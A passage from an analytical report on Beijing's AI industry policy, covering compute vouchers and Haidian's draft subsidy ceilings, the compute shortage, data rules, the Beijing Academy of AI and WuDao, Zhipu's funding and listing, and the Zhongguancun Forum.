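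| City sub-centre, draft | 30% | 0.5 |

The city gives by far its best terms to new-type research institutes, which are city-backed non-profits that choose their own research tasks. Open-source developers get the simplest terms, since they only have to publish a project on one of the listed platforms, such as the clouds of Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance. A city agency picks the projects, the platform supplies records of the compute used, and the bureau pays the developer.

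The city pays the vouchers after a company has used the compute, so they don't help start-ups that can't afford to rent it upfront. Haidian's planned elastic compute laboratory would help such start-ups. The district proposed to pay the laboratory's operator up to 27 million yuan in advance for the first year, and the operator would give compute to at least 30 early-stage teams, or at most 900,000 yuan's worth each.

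### Haidian's draft rules of February 2025

Haidian's draft AI measures are the most generous of the district schemes. A model developer that used Chinese compute could recover up to half its yearly bill, to a maximum of 20 million yuan, with exceptions for major projects:

subsidy = 50% of the bill or 20 million yuan, whichever is smaller

A company could get half of its bill covered, up to 20 million yuan, so the cap starts to bind at a bill of 40 million. The subsidy would cover a third of a 60 million yuan bill and a tenth of a 200 million yuan bill, so the scheme helps a mid-sized developer far more than a leading one. Haidian set aside up to 300 million yuan a year, which would pay for 15 companies at the cap.

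The city's 2026 guide caps combined national, municipal and district subsidies at half the approved cost of a compute contract. If Haidian's terms applied, the company with the 30 million yuan bill would already have reached the limit and could get nothing from the city. The company with the 60 million yuan bill could add the city's 5 million for an industrial project and receive 25 million in all.

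Haidian also proposed "model vouchers" for companies that use other developers' models. The district would cover half of what a company paid to use a Chinese model through its API, up to 5 million yuan a year. The annual budget of 100 million yuan would cover 20 companies at that maximum. For data, the district subsidised the seller. A supplier could receive up to 30% of a dataset's sale price, to a maximum of 3 million yuan, if an unrelated company used the dataset to develop a large model. The budget for these subsidies was 50 million yuan.

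The draft has six yearly ceilings:

- research on core technology: 300 million yuan
- compute subsidies: 300 million
- shared technical platforms: 100 million
- trial applications: 100 million
- model vouchers: 100 million
- data rewards: 50 million

The draft's yearly ceilings add up to 950 million yuan (about $135 million), which is a limit on spending rather than a budget. Some of the draft's other offers have no yearly ceiling. The article on data also includes a grant of up to 100 million yuan for a data-labelling centre, twice the article's ceiling for data rewards, so Haidian would have had to fund the centre separately or over several years.

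It is unclear whether the district kept these numbers in a final version. In November 2025 Sui Xiaofeng, a deputy head of Haidian, said that ten new policies for industry, finance and other areas had a combined budget of over 1 billion yuan, the news site Huanqiu (2025) reported in *京沪携手,“最具投资价值之城”海淀亮相上海进博会*. If the AI rules were among the ten and kept every ceiling, spending under them could use up nearly all of a budget of about that size. Haidian may have lowered the ceilings, or may never have expected to spend up to them.

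### The shortage

When the city's press office presented the measures on AI agents in July 2026, officials acknowledged that a shortage of high-performance compute still constrained the industry. They did not give a cause or mention US export controls.

US export controls very likely contributed to the shortage. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. The restrictions most affect large training clusters, where developers can't easily make up for slow chips by adding more, because moving data between the chips then takes longer. The science commission's 2023 draft described some key technologies as being in other countries' hands and set a goal of bringing AI chips basically under Chinese control by 2025. The shortage a year later suggests that Chinese factories were not yet making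 enough fast chips to replace the missing imports.

China's own policy restricts the choice further. Under the city's 2026 voucher guide, a company gets no subsidy for equipment that national authorities have called a security risk or advised against using. The guide names no products, but such a warning about a foreign chip would make that chip ineligible.

Demand has also grown rapidly. Companies in China were processing more than 500 trillion tokens a day by June 2026, according to Zhang, with ByteDance's Doubao alone accounting for over 180 trillion. Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, temporarily stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions after requests following the release of its Kimi K3 model overloaded its clusters, China Electronics News reported. Such shortages can occur even where chips are freely on sale.

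In response, the city will support processors designed for running models instead of training them, and Zhang said it would use the building of compute centres to improve Chinese chips. The high-end industry plan also includes new Chinese computing architectures, according to Yicai, and better system software, which developers need to move models between different makers' chips.

Officials also want to get more compute from existing machines. In January China Daily, citing the economy and information technology bureau, reported that overall utilisation had risen to over 85%. If that is right, using the remaining idle time would add at most about 18% to the compute available. Larger gains would have to come from software that does more work per chip, and the July measures include systems that reuse earlier calculations or send easy tasks to smaller models.

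Third, the city promised more support for compute and encouraged districts to try vouchers for tokens and agent services, but it didn't set a rate or a budget. Providers bill for models by the token, so a token voucher would work much like a model voucher, which districts already have some experience with. Under Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area's *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南*, vouchers cover half the cost of using a model, up to 5 million yuan, if the developer has filed the model with the national internet regulator.

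Vouchers make compute cheaper for the companies that receive them but do not add to the supply. When machines are scarce, subsidising renters can push up the price, and part of the money then goes to the cloud companies. Token vouchers also reward users or providers for long outputs, even if those outputs are not useful. Zhang named wasted tokens and opaque pricing among the problems of the token business, and the city plans a system for rating token quality. Until that system exists, the main check on waste is that users still pay part of the bill.

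### Data

Developers who want training data face legal uncertainty as well as cost. A hospital or an internet platform may refuse to share valuable records because it does not know who owns them or who would be liable for a leak. Beijing is running a national pilot area for basic data rules to settle these questions. Beijing Youth Daily listed the pilot area's main parts as an AI data training base, a regulatory sandbox for training data, trials in which companies record data as an asset in their accounts, and a system for opening high-quality text and other material to developers.

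The last of these gives companies a new way to get data. The city encourages internet platforms to supply records with personal details removed, which research institutes and companies can pay to use under set conditions. The training base is meant to combine data and computing power, and the digital economy plan extends the idea with a platform that offers data, compute, models and applications together. A company could work with sensitive data there without taking a copy, if the operators set it up that way.

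The sandbox's value to a company that trains on data there depends on which rules officials relax or clarify, and the newspaper's account does not identify any. The city cannot suspend national laws on personal information and copyright.

National rules from 2024 let a free-trade zone draw up a list of data whose export is restricted. Companies in the zone can send any other data abroad without a security assessment, a standard contract for personal information or a certification. According to the digital economy plan, three Beijing agencies issued the city's latest list in 2026.

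Public data is opening more slowly. The science commission's 2023 draft provided for authorised operators to run special zones for financial, transport and spatial data. The city's open-data platform held 1.4 billion records in 2025, and the target for 2030 is 1.7 billion, growth of about 4% a year. The city is also exploring access to health datasets with personal details removed, but the plan mentions only universities and research institutes as users.

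Most published figures measure supply. Beijing Municipal Government's *Introduction to Unique Achievements of Districts of Beijing in Digital Economy* counts more than 150 high-quality datasets released through the city's AI data programme. In the first half of 2026, suppliers and users reached more than 50 "cooperation intentions" for datasets. This is the closest figure to a measure of use, but it counts intentions rather than sales. The city has not reported how many companies entered the sandbox, what they trained there or whether any of those models reached the market.

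The best-documented case is a training ground in the Economic-Technological Development Area that produces new data. It is attached to the humanoid robot innovation centre and reproduces more than 30 real settings in six fields, including homes, factories and medical care. Robots practise tasks there and generate recordings for training other robots. Beijing Youth Daily reported in June 2026 that the centre hoped to be the first in the world to collect a million hours of such data. The newspaper did not report how many hours the centre had collected or which companies had used the data.

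## Haidian's research cluster and the Zhongguancun Forum

Haidian had a large AI industry before the science ministry approved the pilot zone. Xin (2019), in *Funding available for AI startups in Beijing*, cites an industry ministry count of more than 2,000 AI companies in China in 2018, with 20%, or about 400, in Haidian. Tsinghua, Peking University and institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences supplied many of the researchers. Some were already starting companies, including scientists from the Academy's Institute of Automation, which dates from 1956, who founded a data-analysis business in 2017. The state founded and still funds all of these institutions, so government had shaped the district long before it had an AI policy.

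### What the district added in 2019

The Haidian District People's Government used its fifteen measures of May 2019 to offer money at almost every stage between a theory and a product:

- up to 200 million yuan (about $29 million) for a team with a major scientific breakthrough, decided case by case
- up to 10 million yuan for a project on chips, algorithms, basic software or sensors
- up to 10 million yuan each for shared technical platforms and demonstration projects
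- 30% of a company's testing costs, up to 3 million yuan
- a 2 billion yuan fund for scientists who start companies, and a 1 billion yuan fund for early-stage and major projects
- at least 1 million square metres of new or converted business space

In October 2019 the district invited applications for research grants of up to $4.2 million (about 30 million yuan), or 10 million yuan a year for the three years that the measures allow for especially important projects.

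The measures predate the boom in large models. Haidian's officials listed computer vision, speech recognition and autonomous control among their priorities, and on compute they offered only to support leading companies that opened computing platforms to others. In the 2025 rules, compute subsidies were one of the two largest items.

### The academy and WuDao

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence was the district's partner in the 2 billion yuan fund. The science ministry and the city set up the academy in November 2018 under their Zhiyuan Action Plan, three months before the pilot zone. Its backers included Tsinghua, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Baidu, ByteDance and Xiaomi, according to *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), a profile by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. DigiChina found no major public document behind the Zhiyuan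 plan and no specific goals for judging it.

The academy began by funding leading researchers. It planned to appoint 300 over three years and give each a stipend and discretionary funds. Huang Tiejun, then the academy's dean and now its chairman, said they could work on anything not on an unpublished list of excluded projects. By January 2020 the academy had chosen 65 researchers, only four of whom worked in the private sector. By then its ethics centre had also published the Beijing AI Principles.

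As a new-type research institute, the academy controls its own tasks and budget. Beijing Youth Daily reported that the city has separate rules for such institutes on operations, public funding, performance reviews, intellectual property and fixed assets. The academy used this freedom in October 2020 to bring together more than 100 researchers from ten universities, institutes and companies to train very large models. According to Beijing Daily's *北京缘何成为AI创新之源？* (2026), they planned from the start to release the results openly. City officials approved extra money for the academy to buy compute, but the newspaper does not give the amount.

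Eight months later the academy released WuDao 2.0, a model with more than a trillion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Beijing Daily describes it as the largest model in the world at the time, but size is a weak measure of ability, and the newspaper cites no test results.

The experience the researchers gained was probably worth more than the model. The project's technical leads and core developers included Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who later founded Moonshot AI. Beijing Daily also links the project to two smaller model companies, ModelBest and DeepLang.

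Companies now develop Beijing's best-known language models, and the academy has turned to other problems. In June 2026 it presented a model meant to predict how physical objects behave. It also develops FlagOS, software that lets developers run the same AI program on chips from different manufacturers.

The city has since backed three more institutes. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence works on general-purpose agents. The AI for Science Institute, which the mathematician E Weinan set up in 2021, builds models of atoms and materials. The Zhongguancun Institute of Artificial Intelligence opened in 2024 and tries to turn research into usable software.

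Start-ups can also move into incubators. One, the AI Origin Community in Haidian, has more than 300 AI companies. Another, the Zhongguancun AI North Latitude Hub, had attracted over 120 companies and projects since opening in 2025, as Liu Caiyi (2026) reported in *Beijing's Zhongguancun AI hub builds home for tech startups*. The hub offers them offices, compute and help with hiring.

### Who paid for Zhipu?

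Zhipu was founded in June 2019, sixteen months before WuDao began, although Beijing Daily describes Zhipu and the other companies as forming while young researchers matured through the project. Zhipu's founders built it on the work of Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough*. (Zhipu took the name Z.ai in July 2026.) The company started developing its GLM model family in 2020. Tang was involved in both Zhipu and WuDao, so it is hard to separate what the company learned from the public project from what it contributed.

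The academy seems to have owned part of Zhipu too. Innovation Zhiyuan, a company that shares the academy's Chinese name and is probably its commercial arm, contributed intellectual property valued at about 20 million yuan in March 2021 in exchange for 5% of Zhipu. In August 2025 it sold part of its remaining stake for 80 million yuan.

By January 2024 Zhipu had raised about 1.4 billion yuan from investors that included the delivery company Meituan, the payments company Ant Group and several venture capital firms. No fund belonging to Beijing's municipal or district governments invested in those rounds, but such funds invested later, as did those of other cities. Zhipu raised 8.36 billion yuan in total before its stock market listing.

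| Source of money before listing | Million yuan | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing municipal and district funds | 1,200 | 14% |
| Government-backed funds in Tianjin, Shanghai, Zhuhai, Hangzhou and Chengdu | 2,600 | 31% |
| All other investors | 4,564 | 55% |

The last row is mostly private money but also includes the national social security fund and some smaller state investors. Beijing's share is 500 million yuan from Haidian, 300 million from Daxing district and 400 million from the municipal AI fund.

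Other cities' funds therefore invested more than twice as much in Zhipu as Beijing's did. They probably wanted some of its business in return, and Zhipu has subsidiaries in all five cities. TechNode's *Chinese AI startup Zhipu secures over $140 million in new strategic funding* (2025) reported the Hangzhou investment in March. Shanghai's state investors followed with 1 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025), but the rounds counted here include only half of that.

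Government-backed funds supplied more than four-fifths of Zhipu's final funding round before its listing. In *Zhipu makes AI products using LLMs*, Chen considers this reliance on the state a risk. Zhipu had few cheaper funding options because it spent seven yuan on research for every yuan of revenue in 2024. The United States also added it to a trade blacklist in January 2025, restricting its access to American technology.

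Zhipu then turned to a larger source of capital, the stock market. It listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, raising over HK$4.3 billion ($552 million), and closed the day worth HK$57.5 billion, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. At that price the municipal AI fund's stake was worth about HK$1.04 billion, more than twice what the fund had paid, although it could not sell for a year. By June Zhipu was planning to raise another 15 billion yuan in Shanghai, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026). That is almost twice what it had raised before going public.

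Zhipu's models improved over the same period. The Beijing news site Qianlong reported that GLM-5.1 could work on a task by itself for more than eight hours and that Zhipu had adapted its models to run on over 40 Chinese chips. The next version, GLM-5.2, can take in up to 1 million tokens at once.

### Did policy make the cluster?

Several institutions have claimed a part in Zhipu's success. Beijing Youth Daily credited the AI Origin Community with incubating it. Cyberport, Hong Kong's government-backed technology park, described the listing as a result of its own work as an "AI accelerator", and Zhipu's chairman thanked Cyberport and the Hong Kong government. Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) presented the listing as proof of Beijing's place at the forefront of large models.

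Huang Tiejun makes a more careful case for policy. He told Beijing Daily that any success ultimately depends on talent and that talent is Beijing's trump card. He credits the city's decision to pay for the academy's compute with helping China seize the opportunity of large models before it passed.

Zhipu's finances support him. The company raised only 152 million yuan in its main funding round of 2021, so private investors were not yet funding large models on the scale they later did. A university laboratory would also have struggled to assemble 100 people from ten organisations. The academy had the money and freedom to do it, and some of those people went on to lead important companies.

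But those people were already accomplished researchers, and many might have founded companies without WuDao. Zhipu's founders had started theirs before WuDao began. Private investors supported Zhipu for years before Beijing's government funds did, and Haidian had its roughly 400 AI companies before the fifteen measures or the pilot zone.

Developers in other cities also succeeded without an equivalent of the academy. A hedge fund created DeepSeek in Hangzhou, and DeepSeek's open model put heavy pressure on Beijing's start-ups in early 2025. Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) describes how Baichuan and 01.AI, both in Beijing, scaled back their work on foundation models, while Moonshot refocused on them. MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, filed for a Hong Kong listing around the same time as Zhipu.

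DeepSeek is good evidence that a leading developer does not need a city-backed institute, but weaker evidence that Beijing's institute made no difference. Hangzhou and Shanghai also have strong universities, AI policies and pilot zones, so neither city shows what private capital would have done alone.

According to Beijing's science commission, the city has 30% of China's AI scholars, over 40% of the Chinese scholars on a list of the world's most influential, and more than half of the country's AI unicorns. Talent could explain part of Beijing's share of unicorns, but that share is larger than its share of scholars. Policy could account for some of the difference, as could investors, customers or the quality of the best laboratories.

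Talent is the more convincing explanation for the cluster's location in Haidian. The city's money probably let researchers there start training very large models before private investors would have paid for it. It is unclear how much earlier they started, but a comparison with similar researchers who did not join WuDao would help answer that.

### The Zhongguancun Forum

Beijing also promotes the cluster through the Zhongguancun Forum, which began in 2007, according to CGTN (2026). Haidian called the forum a top brand in its 2019 measures, which offered up to 5 million yuan towards international AI exchanges. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission proposed in its draft of the 2023–2025 plan to support the forum's AI sessions and use the forum to keep raising Beijing's international influence in AI, but it did not set a measure of that influence.

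The forum is now a national event. Lin Xin, a vice-minister of science, presented the 2026 programme to the press (China Daily, *Forum eyes tech-industrial innovation*, 2026). Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who sits on the Communist Party's top committee, spoke at the opening (Beijing Daily, *Ding Xuexiang and Yin Li Address the Opening Ceremony*, 2026). He announced that China would open some of its major scientific projects and facilities to the world (Cheng and Yang, *China promotes open science cooperation*, 2026).

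More than 1,000 guests from over 100 countries and regions attended the forum between 25 and 29 March. CGTN's *2026 ZGC Forum Annual Conference Begins in Beijing* (2026) reported more than 100 events, including over 20 to match technology buyers with sellers, and more than 500 projects seeking partners or investors. The guest figures are a poor measure of how many people travelled to Beijing for the forum. Peking University (2026), for example, reported that three of its own international faculty were among those invited.

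The 2026 Zhongguancun Forum held an AI Theme Day on 27 March, with a main session on open-source AI and six parallel sessions. The day included the launches of FlagOS 2.0, a Beijing AI association and an open-source alliance, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *'AI Theme Day' Starts as Part of 2026 ZGC Forum Annual Conference* (2026).

### From announcement to use

Some products shown at the forum reached users. In 2024 Tsinghua and the start-up Shengshu presented Vidu, a model that generates video, and Shengshu opened it to the public that summer. In 2025 the academy presented RoboBrain, a model for controlling robots, and released it openly. Both products were nearly finished when their developers publicised them at the forum, so these examples do not show that the forum helped to create anything.

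Alliances and associations are harder to judge because the announcements cover only their launch. The open-source alliance would need to produce shared software or joint projects to count as a success. The matchmaking events are similarly hard to judge because the number of projects presented doesn't show how many contracts were signed.

The organisers of a related event on 10 November 2026 came closer to reporting results. They published 67 examples of AI in use, selected under an August 2024 plan to spread AI through Zhongguancun Science City, the science park area in Haidian. Beijing Daily reported that one company's agent prepares a briefing on a local business in one minute instead of at least an hour, and that more than 50 organisations use it. The same company's assistant for doctors is in over 200 medical institutions and has reportedly raised early diagnosis of chronic disease in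 their primary care by 15–20%. The newspaper does not compare these institutions with similar ones that lack the assistant, so other improvements in care may explain part of the gain.

### Shanghai's larger stage

The forum's main domestic rival for attention in AI is the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Unlike the forum, which covers all of science and technology, Shanghai's conference is devoted to AI. The science ministry and Shanghai's government organised it, and more than 170,000 people attended the first one in 2018, according to DigiChina. That figure counts general attendance, so it is not comparable with the Zhongguancun Forum's 1,000 guests. Elon Musk and Jack Ma headlined the second conference. Beijing's nearest equivalent is the academy's annual conference for researchers. Two Turing Award winners, including the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie, spoke at its opening in June 2026,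 as Liu Sitong (2026) reported in *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference*.

Beijing companies also exhibit at Shanghai's AI conference. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on the eve of the July 2026 event and drew crowds to its stand. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any other open model at the time. Beijing Daily reported that it ranked third in the world on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *The smart path to AI* (2026), published by the Beijing-based state magazine Beijing Review, treated the conference as an overview of China's whole AI industry.

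The timing suggests that Moonshot, a leading Beijing company, saw Shanghai's conference as a good moment to seek attention. But Moonshot may simply have finished the model in July, and Yang had spoken at the Zhongguancun Forum in March.

Sales abroad are more direct evidence of international influence than attendance at either event. After Zhipu released GLM-5.1, its coding subscriptions sold quickly overseas, and it raised prices there. Beijing Daily reported that foreign users then shared instructions for buying the same subscriptions through Zhipu's Chinese site for less than half the overseas price.
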